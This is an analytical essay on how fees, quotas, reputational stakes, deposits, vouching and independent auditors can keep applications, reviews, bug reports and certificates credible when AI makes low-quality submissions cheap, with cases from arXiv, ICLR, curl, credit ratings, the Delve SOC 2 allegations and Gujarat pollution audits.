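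For a fee to signal quality, candidates also have to know their own chances. Someone who overrates their ability will pay as readily as someone who is good, and an expert who underrates theirs may not pay. A fee therefore measures confidence, which is a reasonable guide to quality among experienced freelancers who have seen how their applications turn out, and probably a worse one among people applying for a first job.

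### Do fees favour the rich?

The common objection that fees favor the rich is much weaker when the prize is itself money, because a hundred dollars of profit, like the fee, matters more to a poor freelancer than to a rich one. The remaining problem is that the fee is certain and comes first, while the job is uncertain and comes later. At $5 per application, someone who needs fifty applications to find work must have $250 before earning anything. A deposit returned to honest senders would lower their eventual cost, but they would still need the cash up front.

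The objection is stronger when the prize isn't money. Suppose a typical author would pay $1,000 to have a paper accepted. A poor author, to whom each dollar matters three times as much, would pay $333, and a rich author, to whom it matters half as much, would pay $2,000. If reviewers accept half of strong papers and a tenth of weak ones, the poor author will pay up to $167 to submit a strong paper, and the rich author will pay up to $200 to submit a weak one. Any fee that deters the rich author's weak paper will therefore also deter the poor author's strong one.

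Better reviewing solves more of this problem than a lower fee does. If reviewers accept only 2% of weak papers, a rich author will pay no more than $40 to submit one. A $100 fee then deters that author but not the poor author of a strong paper. The fee's unfairness and its failure to reveal quality both arise because weak work is too likely to be accepted.

Exemptions can also help. The AI conference IJCAI-ECAI 2026 announced in its call for papers that it would charge $100 per submission but waive the fee for any paper whose authors had nothing else under submission. The charge then falls on people who submit in volume, and the conference said it would spend the proceeds on its reviewers. Computing puzzles raise no money for reviewing, and Dwork and Naor regretted that solving theirs served no useful purpose beyond deterrence.

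How a platform sets the price matters too. The availability badge had a fixed price of about $16 a year, so probably few workers in technical fields went without it for lack of money. The three boosted places went to the highest bidders, so their price rises with what rivals can spend. LaMontagne concludes that a small cost does not disadvantage strong candidates. The reported results support this on average, but they don't compare rich and poor workers. The platform also earns more when workers bid more, which gives it a reason to sell places whether or not they improve hiring.

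### Limits on numbers

Giving everyone the same allowance removes the advantage of wealth. LaMontagne reports that Greenhouse, which makes hiring software, has tried this by letting applicants flag a limited number of openings as a "dream job". Flags are free, but using one on a job means not using it on another, so applicants tend to flag the jobs they most want or have the best chance of getting.

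An allowance reveals less about quality than a fee can, because strong and weak candidates receive the same number of flags and can all use them. A flag shows that the job ranks high among the sender's own choices, but not how the sender compares with other candidates. That may be enough for an employer who has many qualified applicants and wants to know which would accept an offer.

Quotas on academic papers aim mainly to reduce volume. In October 2026, arXiv, the site where many scientists post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), called the cap a stopgap and reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. They rose another 4.4% in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite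 author cap* (2026). Doubling in two years works out at about 3% a month, so October's growth was faster than the recent average. One month's total cannot show how many papers would have arrived without the cap.

A small example shows why a cap might achieve so little. Suppose 900 careful authors each submit one good paper, and 100 mass producers each submit ten poor ones. Of the 1,900 papers, 47% are good. A limit of two per person cuts the mass producers' total to 200 papers and raises the share of good ones to 82%. So a quota can make a submission more informative if the people who send the most also send the worst. But if another 900 people each use AI to write one poor paper, the cap doesn't affect them and the share falls to 45%. Co-authors can also get around a per-submitter limit by taking turns to submit.

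Funders also face a surge in submissions. After one lead researcher submitted more than 40 grant applications in a single round, the US National Institutes of Health limited lead researchers to six applications each per year in *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications* (2025). Few researchers had come near six, so the rule is aimed at extreme cases. Like arXiv's cap, it doesn't affect someone who uses AI to write one weak submission.

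The greater benefit of a quota may be that it gives reviewers more time for each paper. If reviewers have 1,000 hours between them, they can spend about 32 minutes on each of 1,900 papers, or 55 minutes on each of 1,100. Reviewers who read more carefully will accept fewer weak papers, so acceptance becomes a better signal of quality even though submission does not. Fees that reduce the number of submissions have the same effect.

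Every quota also depends on counting people. An applicant with five accounts has five times as many flags, and AI agents can now open and run accounts. *Clear Human Web* proposes that a person should vouch for every browser, with a proof that limits how many identities anyone can hold on one site. That would make a per-person quota enforceable against software, but it would not stop people from renting out their unused allowance, as some already do with their home internet connections.

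## When does putting a reputation or a deposit at risk make an endorsement credible?

Honest and dishonest senders pay the same fee, but an endorser loses a stake only if the endorsement proves false, so an honest endorser can in principle lose nothing. Many endorsements already put something at stake. A doctor who signs a false certificate risks losing their licence, and colleagues may stop reading references from a professor who recommends unqualified students.

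If G is the gain from one false endorsement, p the chance that someone catches it and S the stake, honesty pays when

p × S > G.

Suppose a reviewer can earn 10 by praising a bad product, readers find out 2% of the time, and the reviewer then loses a reputation worth 1,000. The reviewer gains 10 from a false endorsement but loses 20 on average, so the reviewer stays honest. Any reputation worth more than 500 would be enough.

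### One false endorsement or a hundred

This calculation covers one false endorsement at a time. A reviewer with a language model can issue a hundred before anyone has checked the first. The chance that readers catch at least one is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. Because the reviewer can lose the reputation only once, the expected loss is about 867. The hundred endorsements bring in 1,000, so cheating is profitable.

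| False endorsements before the first check | Total gain | Chance that readers catch at least one | Expected loss with a stake of 1,000 | Stake needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2% | 20 | 500 |
| 10 | 100 | 18% | 183 | 547 |
| 80 | 800 | 80% | 801 | 998 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 87% | 867 | 1,153 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | almost 100% | 1,000 | 10,000 |

For n false endorsements, the stake has to exceed

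n × G / [1 − (1 − p)^n].

When there are many endorsements, the denominator of this fraction is close to 1, so the stake has to grow in proportion to the number of endorsements.

Catching a larger share of false endorsements helps only a little. If readers caught 20% instead of 2%, the number of false endorsements needed to make cheating profitable would rise only from 81 to 100, because readers already catch most reviewers who cheat on that scale. Catching false endorsements sooner helps much more. If readers judged each endorsement before the reviewer could issue the next, the reviewer would risk 1,000 to gain 10 on the hundredth false endorsement, just as on the first.

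A platform that relies on stakes therefore needs to limit how many endorsements a person can have awaiting a verdict, to 80 in this example. It could instead require a separate deposit of more than 500 for each endorsement, which works at any volume. But an honest reviewer with 100 endorsements pending would have over 50,000 tied up.

### A good name as a stake

A reputation is worth something only if it brings in future profit. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied firms whose promises no court can enforce. They assumed that all customers soon hear about a firm that cheats and never trust it again. Even then, firms in an ordinary competitive market would cheat, because competition pushes prices down to cost and leaves no future profit to lose. To keep firms honest, customers have to pay more than good quality costs to produce,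 so that a firm that cheats loses that premium on its later sales.

A high premium can keep an assessor honest only if a cheat can't sell too many reports before customers catch on, because the cheat collects the premium on worthless reports too. Take an assessor who writes ten careful reports a year when the interest rate is 5%. Earning the premium on ten reports every year is worth 200 premiums today. If customers take a year to notice worthless reports, a cheat would have to sell 210 of them in that year to match this. An assessor who can sell more than 210 will cheat however high the premium is.

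Klein and Leffler put the limit at a 20-fold increase in output and called the condition "quite reasonable". It is reasonable for a factory, which needs machines and materials to expand, but it fails for an assessor who can write ten careful reports a year or ten thousand careless ones with AI. Faster detection helps here too, since the limit would rise to about 240-fold if customers noticed within a month.

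Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, analysed how large the premium has to be. An earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), gives a simple formula for the price of a good product:

price = c + r × (c − c₀),

where c is the cost of good quality, c₀ is the cost of the worst product a firm can sell, and r is the interest rate over the time customers need to notice a fall in quality. If a careful report costs 100 to write, a worthless one costs nothing, and customers notice within a year, the price at 5% interest is 105. If they need ten years, it is 163. If they have only a 2% chance of noticing each year, it is 350.

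Cheap fakes do little damage in this version of the model. If a worthless report used to cost 40 to produce and AI cuts that cost to zero, the price of a careful report rises only from 103 to 105. The rise is small because each firm sells one report per period, so a cheat saves money on that report but can't produce more. AI threatens reputations much more by letting cheats sell more reports than by saving them effort on each one.

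The future profit that an endorser puts at risk also has to come from people who want accurate verdicts. An auditor that relies on the company it audits for its next contract has to protect its reputation with both that company and investors, and these aims can conflict.

### Reviewers with papers of their own

The AI conference ICLR puts its reviewers' own submissions at stake. After an outcry over AI-written reviews at its 2026 conference, ICLR announced that reviewers who post very poor reviews, with false claims or invented references, could have their own papers rejected. Detection software flags suspicious reviews, and area chairs look for concrete evidence before anyone acts. ICLR also asked authors to report bad reviews of their papers.

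Many reviewers have a lot at stake. Suppose a careless review saves five hours, and a reviewer would give 500 hours of work to have a paper accepted. If the paper has ICLR's average chance of acceptance, 27%, it is worth 135 hours to the reviewer, so a 4% chance of detection is enough to deter carelessness. If the paper has only a 5% chance, it is worth 25 hours, and deterrence takes a 20% chance of detection. The threat is therefore less effective for reviewers whose own papers are weak, and it doesn't deter those who have submitted nothing. Volume is a smaller problem than in the example above, because a conference assigns each reviewer a limited number of papers.

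Carelessness is much less likely to be detected in a flattering review than in a hostile one, because authors have every reason to report a careless rejection but not careless praise. The AI-assisted reviews that Sharma and colleagues studied were too generous to weak papers, which is the error that authors are least likely to report.

Area chairs can also prove only some kinds of carelessness. r02b, in *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, describes a reviewer who complained of too much empty space in a paper, probably because the AI could not read its figures. An area chair can check that in seconds. But if a review calls the same paper "solid but incremental" without anyone having read it, the review contains nothing an area chair could prove false.

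ICLR had already set out the penalty in its reviewer guide and an earlier post, yet Emi's detector labelled 21% of the conference's reviews as fully AI-written. The written threat therefore did not deter a large minority of reviewers, although some of them may have used AI, checked the result and broken no rule that ICLR would punish. Reviewers will probably judge the next threat by how many papers ICLR rejected as a penalty, and the conference promised to publish an account.

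### Rewards for finding bugs

Software projects receive similar claims from strangers, who report security flaws in their code. Many projects pay for genuine reports through schemes called bug bounties. The experience of curl, a free data-transfer program with perhaps 30 billion installations, shows what happens when a false report can earn money and its sender has nothing to lose.

The curl project paid people who reported security flaws, from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. According to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), about one report in six used to identify a real vulnerability, but the rate fell to one in 20 or 30 as people asked chatbots to find flaws and sent in the results. One report described a convincing attack on a function that did not exist in curl.

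Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, required reporters to say whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree. At the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying for reports altogether.

This change removed the gain from false reports instead of raising the stake. If a false report can earn nothing, even a tiny penalty is enough to deter one. But the change also removed the reward for genuine finds, so a project that does this risks losing good reporters along with the bad ones.

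That did not happen to curl. The flood had largely stopped by late February, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl security moves again*, although the project had also changed the site where it took reports, which may have helped. In March it returned to the old site, HackerOne, still without rewards. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), reports then arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, but 15–16% of them were real vulnerabilities, about the same share as before AI. Nearly all the reporters used AI. In October the project prepared a release that fixed 22 vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

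Better AI tools probably explain more of the recovery than the end of the bounty does. Ending payments could explain a drop in junk reports but is unlikely to explain a doubling of total reports. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) dates the change to about March, a month after payments stopped, and developers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend. One developer whose project had never offered a bounty reported a 600% increase in reports, so money was not the only motive for sending them.

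A stake discourages false claims, but it doesn't create time to check accurate ones, which can also overwhelm a project. By May, curl was receiving more than one accurate report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg was working longer hours than ever, according to passages quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer.

On October 1, 2026, by contrast, Google suspended its bounty for flaws in its open-source software until 2027. Poireault reported in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (2026) that the reason was a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". The scheme paid $100 to $31,337. Google exempted reports about its software supply chain and kept its other bounties open. The comparison with curl is only suggestive evidence that unpaid reporters send better reports than paid ones, because curl is a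 single well-known program whose reporters may value the credit, while Google's scheme covered many projects.

Apple kept paying for bug reports but limited how many a researcher can have open, which is the remedy the arithmetic above supports. It also requires a working exploit or other reliable proof. If someone repeatedly sends untested AI findings, Apple can pause their reports for 180 days, and more than two pauses can lead to removal from the scheme, according to eSecurity Planet's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*. The cap can also get in the way of valid reports, such as one about a Mac flaw described in the same article.

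Bug bounty platforms are also using AI to check reports. HackerOne now offers automated validation, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Its main benefit for a reputation scheme would be speed, because someone whose false report is caught quickly has less time to send many more while their reputation is still good.

### Vouching for strangers

A newcomer with no reputation can rely on someone else's. The paper site arXiv has long required many first-time submitters to get an endorsement from an established author. In February 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a tool that applies the idea to open-source software, whose maintainers now receive large amounts of worthless AI-written code. Projects that use it accept code only from people a trusted member has vouched for, and members can block a bad contributor by "denouncing" them.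 Hashimoto made the tool because he believed AI had removed the natural barrier that used to let projects trust contributors by default.

Vouch lets each project decide who may vouch and what happens after a denunciation, according to its description on Ecosyste.ms, a software catalogue. A member who vouches for a bad contributor therefore loses nothing unless the project adds a penalty. That may not matter within one project, because a maintainer who vouches for a stranger will have to read the stranger's code. The vouch is credible because a careless one would make more work for the maintainer.

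Projects can combine their lists to see whether another project already trusts a newcomer, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*. Sharing lists gives contributors more to lose, because one denunciation can shut them out of many projects. It also makes a careless or purchased vouch more valuable, because that vouch is now accepted by every project sharing the list, while the person who gave it reads code for only one. Pooled vouches probably need a rule that takes away the right to vouch from people whose newcomers often turn out badly.

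### Deposits that come back

People who have no reputation can put money at stake instead. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposes an "attention bond" for email. Each person sets the deposit that a stranger must put up to send them a message. After reading the message, the recipient either returns the deposit or keeps it. Friends and earlier correspondents pay nothing.

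Unlike a filter or a tax, the bond makes use of the sender's own knowledge of what the message contains. Someone writing to a lost friend expects the money back, but a spammer doesn't. Even a small bond would have made unprofitable the pharmacy spam campaign that Kanich and colleagues measured. If 1% of its recipients had each kept a one-cent bond, the spammers would have forfeited about $35,000, almost 13 times what the campaign earned.

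Loder and colleagues also showed that a bond can do better than a perfect filter. Suppose a survey is worth $5 to the researcher sending it, and answering it takes 50 cents' worth of the reader's time. A perfect filter would block it, because the reader doesn't want it. With a $1 bond that the reader keeps, the survey gets through and both sides gain.

The weakness of an attention bond is that the recipient decides whether to keep the money and profits from keeping it. Loder and colleagues acknowledged that recipients might misstate their interests to attract messages and collect the bonds. In *Attention Bonds* (Internet and e-mail policy and practice, 2008), the email expert John Levine expected outright fraud, with criminals tricking people into writing to them and keeping the money. Loder and colleagues suggested studying a variant in which the kept bonds go to charity. That would remove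 the temptation, but it would also end the compensation that lets a bond work better than a filter.

Levine also had practical objections. PayPal handled about 500,000 payments a day at the time, and he estimated that bonds on one email in a hundred would require about a thousand times as many. A two-dollar bond would also take much of a week's spare income from someone at an internet café in Ghana or Nepal, who might not have a bank account to pay it from. *Investigating pricing solutions to combat spam* (Joseph and Thevaranjan, 2008) examines a version called bonded senders, in which an intermediary holds the money. That suits companies that send marketing emails better than it suits individuals. The sender records that email providers eventually used against spam work more like a reputation than a deposit.

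Deposits are more practical where there are fewer messages and money already changes hands, as in bug bounties. One reader of Brockmeier's article proposed charging $10 for each bug report and paying $20 for a valid one. That would have been a bad deal for honest reporters, because half their reports would need to be valid for them to break even, and only one curl report in six was valid before AI.

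Larger rewards widen the range of deposits that deter only careless reporters. Suppose the project pays $500 and returns the deposit when a reported flaw is real, and that careful reporters are right one time in six and careless ones one time in 25. Careless reporters earn an average reward of $20 per report, so they lose money on average if the deposit is above $21. Careful reporters earn an average reward of $83 and come out ahead with any deposit below $100. But they still forfeit the deposit five times for each success, so a deposit on claims that are often wrong in good faith works much like a fee.

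Some schemes would use the stake to pay whoever exposes a false endorsement. OpenZeppelin's *toward a secure code ecosystem* proposed that software developers back their own packages, or those of people they trust, with blockchain tokens. Security researchers who found flaws would receive a share of the tokens. A larger stake would then also make detection more likely, because it would attract more people to look for flaws. But the reward also invites false accusations, which AI makes easy to produce, and somebody still has to decide whether a reported flaw is real.

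### Cheap names

A cheat who can start again under a new name risks only the cost of the new name. If the reviewer in the first example can buy a comparable account for 50, the reviewer has only 50 at stake, however severe the penalty, and the expected loss from a false endorsement falls from 20 to 1. Klein and Leffler avoided this problem by assuming that a firm could not return to the industry under another name after its customers had abandoned it.

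Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what a community can do when its members can change names freely. In their model, members meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If one cheats a cooperating partner, the cheater gains 2 and the partner loses 1. When everyone treats strangers well, a cheater can take a new name after each meeting and gain 2 instead of 1 every time without being punished.

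The community can protect itself by letting established members exploit newcomers at first. A newcomer then loses 1 instead of gaining 1, so someone who cheats and returns under a new name gives up 2, more than the cheating gained. Friedman and Resnick call this paying one's dues. They proved that no other arrangement supports substantially more cooperation in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes or act out of malice. Some distrust of newcomers is therefore unavoidable when people can freely change names. In one online support group for parents of premature babies, members began checking who was really a parent after an impostor deceived them, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

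Requirements for newcomers work only if one cheat would struggle to meet them under many names. Stenberg wants reporting sites to let projects set a minimum account age and limit how often people can report, which makes honest newcomers wait. But someone who opens a thousand accounts at once waits no longer than someone who opens one, and AI agents can fill those accounts with harmless activity in the meantime. A public registry of ratings for AI agents would have the same problem, because one operator could create many agents that rate each other highly. Recording the ratings on a blockchain would stop anyone from altering them later, but it would not show that the raters were independent.

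Charging for each new name removes the need for dues, but it excludes people who would gain little from joining. Friedman and Resnick preferred a credential that a trusted provider issues to each person only once per community. The name on it is unrelated to the person's real name, and encryption keeps even the provider from linking the two. A group of health forums could count as one community, so someone expelled from one forum could not join another under a new name. This idea is now known as personhood credentials.

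Ford and Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties" in 2008, at which people turn up in person to receive one online identity each. The method relies on the fact that a body can be in only one place at a time, which software cannot fake. People have to travel, and everyone has to trust an organiser to count the attendees and make sure that nobody collects two identities.

A credential of this kind stops a cheat from escaping a penalty, but one person with an AI model can still issue a hundred false endorsements before the first verdict, so a platform still needs to limit how many can be pending. The credential also makes an unfair ban permanent. A reporter whom a project bans unfairly can now start again under a new name, but could not if each person had only one identity for life, so strict identity rules need a way to appeal.

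### Slow verdicts and cautious endorsers

Endorsers lose their stake only after someone establishes that the endorsement was false, which for many endorsements takes years or never happens. Testing usually shows within days whether a reported bug exists, but people may never agree on whether a paper was original enough to publish. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, showed that reputations work imperfectly because they reward quality only after a delay. An endorser who plans to retire before the endorsement is judged has no future profit to protect.

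A deposit solves the problem of retirement but is expensive to hold for a long time. Someone who leaves 1,000 for ten years in a deposit that pays no interest gives up about 630 that the money could have earned at 5% a year. Even an honest endorser pays this in full, so a deposit is nearly free only for claims that somebody can settle quickly.

Putting something at risk can also keep honest endorsers from approving candidates who are probably good. Suppose an endorser earns 10 for every approval, right or wrong, and loses 1,000 if a wrong one is exposed. If a wrong approval has a 2% chance of being exposed, the endorser will approve any candidate who is more likely than not to be good. If that chance rises to 50%, the endorser will approve only candidates who are at least 98% certain to be good. Those approvals are very reliable, but a candidate with a 95% chance of being good now gets no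 endorsement, and an employer who would gladly have hired them misses out too.

One way to reduce this is to let endorsers state how sure they are and take a share of their stake equal to the square of their error. An endorser who says "90%" about a candidate would lose 81% of the stake if the candidate turns out badly and 1% if the candidate turns out well. Someone who believes 90% would lose 9% on average by saying so and 10% by claiming certainty, so endorsers do better by admitting doubt. They still lose something on average, so they need pay or goodwill to take part.

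Fear can suppress criticism as well as praise. Buyers and sellers on the auction site eBay rated each other, and Friedman and Resnick note that users apparently hesitated to post negative comments in case the other side retaliated. Concern for their own reputations kept traders honest, but it also gave them a reason not to criticize dishonest ones.

Newcomers bear most of the cost. In Shapiro's model, a new firm has to sell good products at the price of the worst ones until customers learn their quality, and it recovers the loss later through a price premium. In the earlier example, it gives up 100 at the start and earns back 5 a year. An established firm or a newcomer with savings can afford that, but a student sending a first bug report or a first paper may not be able to wait that long. Endorsers who risk their own standing will also prefer people they already know. A project can help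 newcomers by giving them small tasks whose results it can check quickly, so that they build a reputation without an endorsement.

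## Why do certificates fail when the certified party pays for them?

Companies usually choose and pay the auditors and rating agencies that assess them, and many want a good verdict more than an accurate one. Certifiers sell little except their reputations, so one whose verdicts prove worthless should lose its business. But when clients want good verdicts, a certifier can prosper through a reputation for leniency. Even a scrupulously honest certifier can tell the public very little.

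### Selling as little information as possible

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied a certifier that has no competitors, measures quality perfectly and never lies. It decides only what to charge and how much to disclose. Suppose products are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 100, each seller knows their own product's quality, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth.

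If the certifier publishes exact scores, its most profitable fee is 25. Sellers who would score above 50 pay it, and the rest don't. A seller at exactly 50 is indifferent because it keeps 25 after the fee, the same price it would get without certification. Half the sellers pay, so the certifier earns an average of 12.5 per seller in the market.

If the certifier publishes only a list of the sellers who paid, and buyers assume that unlisted products are worthless, every seller will pay just under 50 to be listed, because a listed product sells for the average of 50. The certifier earns four times as much, and buyers know no more than they did before it opened.

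Lizzeri found that in many settings a monopoly certifier reveals only whether quality is above some minimum standard. A vague certificate appeals to any seller who would look suspicious without one, not just to the better sellers who would want an exact score. In this model, competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. But certifiers willing to bend their verdicts can also compete by being more lenient, and credit ratings are the best-documented case.

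### Shopping for a rating

Investors use credit ratings to judge how likely a borrower is to repay, but the borrower usually pays for the rating. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded. That alone does not prove bias, because an honest agency could also have failed to foresee the housing crash.

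Comparisons between raters with different motives are better evidence. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises two. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and that the gap predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the borrower-paid agency probably had more business to lose.

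In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) model a market in which agencies understate risk to win business, borrowers buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value. Agencies inflate ratings more in booms, when investors are more trusting and an agency has less to fear from being wrong. Competition can make the problem worse, because each additional agency gives a borrower another chance of a good rating.

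Shopping for ratings makes them less informative even if no agency inflates them. Suppose each agency gives a top rating to 90% of good bonds and, by mistake, to 10% of bad ones, a likelihood ratio of 9. If a borrower asks three agencies whose errors are independent and publishes only the best result, 99.9% of good bonds and 27% of bad ones get a top rating. The ratio falls to 3.7, and with ten agencies it would fall to 1.5. The cost of each extra opinion limits shopping, and AI lowers that cost.

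An earlier version of the *Credit Ratings Game* paper recommended that borrowers pay before they learn the rating and that agencies publish every rating they produce. According to Duflo and colleagues, New York's attorney general secured upfront payment in a 2008 agreement with the agencies. Upfront payment removes the agency's reason to inflate a rating to earn the current fee, but the borrower can still hide a poor rating or take its next bond to another agency.

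### The accusations against Delve

Companies that sell software to other businesses often hold their customers' data, and the customers cannot easily inspect how well the companies protect it. Many customers ask for a SOC 2 report instead. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the main US accounting body, sets the criteria, and a licensed accounting firm examines the company's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, as Umesh (2026) explains in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*.

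According to Corporate Compliance Insights, no law requires a SOC 2 report, but large customers' purchasing departments do, and they often look no further once they have one. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that a clean report does not guarantee security. This resembles Lizzeri's market because a vendor without a report looks suspicious, while a vendor with one may have shown little more than that it paid for an audit.

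Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million, sells software that helps companies obtain these reports quickly. In March 2026 an anonymous group of customers accused it of faking them. DeepDelver (2026) alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and that cooperative audit firms then signed them. If so, Delve broke a basic rule of auditing, that whoever helps put controls in place cannot also judge whether they work.

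The group relied on reports linked from a spreadsheet that Delve had allegedly left publicly accessible. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of the 494 reports were nearly identical and had the same typo. Development Corporate, a business blog, describes the finding more narrowly, as identical boilerplate text in 99.8% of the reports.

Delve disputes the accusations. It attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. IANS reports that Delve also said customers can choose their own auditor, and WeMoral reports that Delve's chief executive called the source a hacker.

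The template defence has some force, since honest auditors also reuse standard wording, and a news report reposted by Infinity Compliance describes the leaked documents as drafts. But it doesn't address the more serious claim that auditors' conclusions existed before clients had supplied any information. Investigators could test that claim by comparing the signed reports with the dates on which clients uploaded their evidence. The second defence is weaker. DeepDelver claims that more than 99% of clients used one of two audit firms, but even a free choice of auditor would be no safeguard, because it lets clients shop for leniency.

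DeepDelver's account of its own side's conduct is more believable because it is unflattering. One member's company adopted Delve's ready-made security policies knowing they were inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them. It also received a public web page listing its security measures before it had done any of the work on them, and says the page helped it close sales. Delve's staff reassured the company that no client had ever failed an audit. That could be because clients went to audit only when they were ready, but if unprepared companies always pass too, a passing report has a likelihood ratio of 1.

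Several clients, including the software companies Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced they were moving to rivals, according to Inc. The start-up investor Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, parted ways with it, according to another report on Infinity Compliance. On April 4, Delve said it had been silent because of ongoing cybersecurity and forensic investigations. It has stayed in business and offered every customer a free repeat audit and penetration test, in which testers try to break into a company's systems. WeMoral mentions a class action. There appears to be no public charge, court ruling or official finding on whether the reports were fraudulent.

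The certified companies' customers may have relied on worthless reports, and IANS warns that companies that trusted the reports may be legally liable.

### What the accounting profession has done

The AICPA requires accounting firms in its programme to have another firm review their work, but only once every three years, according to its *Peer Review Summary* (2025). The firm under review usually chooses and pays its reviewer, so the reviewer has a milder version of the same conflict of interest.

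In May 2026 the AICPA told peer reviewers to examine SOC 2 work more closely, according to Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Audit Quality Faces New Pressure As Vendor Risk Grows*. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* links the guidance to the growing number of these audits. CertPro, a compliance company, says reviewers should examine several reports from firms that produce many, and check how those firms use templates and automated platforms.

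Other changes are under discussion. In August the AICPA was considering how technology and private-equity ownership affect its rules on auditors' independence (Cohn, 2026, *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence*). In October it published draft SOC 2 criteria, which would apply to audits starting on or after December 31, 2027. Umesh reports that the draft adds points on AI, such as attempts to manipulate a model through its instructions. In November the AICPA opened a second consultation, on how SOC 2 reports describe a company's systems (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

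New criteria change what auditors look for in a client's systems, but neither consultation proposes to change who picks or pays the auditor. Closer peer review could catch a firm that signs whatever it receives, though a firm that issues 500 reports a year could issue 1,500 in the three years between reviews.

### How much of this was AI?

If DeepDelver is right, Delve's product had almost no working AI. The group says customers clicked through forms that Delve had filled in beforehand, including ten standard risks, three invented security incidents and minutes of board meetings that never took place. Most of the advertised connections to other software were places to upload screenshots. The product did have an AI chatbot, which told one customer more than half the time that the evidence on the platform was not good enough.

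Copying a document 494 times takes a word processor and a willing auditor, both of which existed long before language models. Corporate Compliance Insights suggests that Delve may have "industrialized" an older problem.

AI may have mattered more as a sales argument. DeepDelver's member says Delve first quoted $15,000 for a SOC 2 report, then dropped to $6,000 with a second certificate and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if everything else were free, that would be $30 an hour for the testing. A price that far below the cost of the work used to be a sign that nobody would do it. When the seller says AI does the work, the price sounds plausible, and for some sellers the claim will be true.

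Better AI would also have made the alleged fraud harder to find. DeepDelver noticed that the reports matched, but a language model could have given each client different wording, risks and board minutes for a few cents, and comparing the texts would have revealed nothing.

### Auditors that the plants did not choose

The best evidence on a remedy comes from audits of smoke and waste water in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the regulator.

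On paper, the system already had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI-era assessments. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could keep a client for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off any firm that filed false reports. But the regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use, so it barely reviewed them, and firms had little reason to fear being caught. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, and some auditors charged as little as 10,000. A proper audit cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

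Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to new rules.

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor by lot.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
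- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old rules, without the auditors there knowing in advance. The results differed most for soot and dust from boiler chimneys. The auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors put 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, while the colleges found 19% there. Auditors could invent a reading just inside the limit at no cost, and it presumably attracted less attention than a very clean one.

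The table combines all the pollutants. Its last two rows follow from the first two, assuming auditors never failed a reading that was truly within the limit. If they sometimes did, they passed more violations than the table shows, and the likelihood ratios are lower.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
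| Share of violations that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |
| Likelihood ratio of a "within the limit" verdict | 1.5 | 7 |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. But for soot and dust, auditors still put 39% of plants in the band just under the limit, while the colleges put 14% there.

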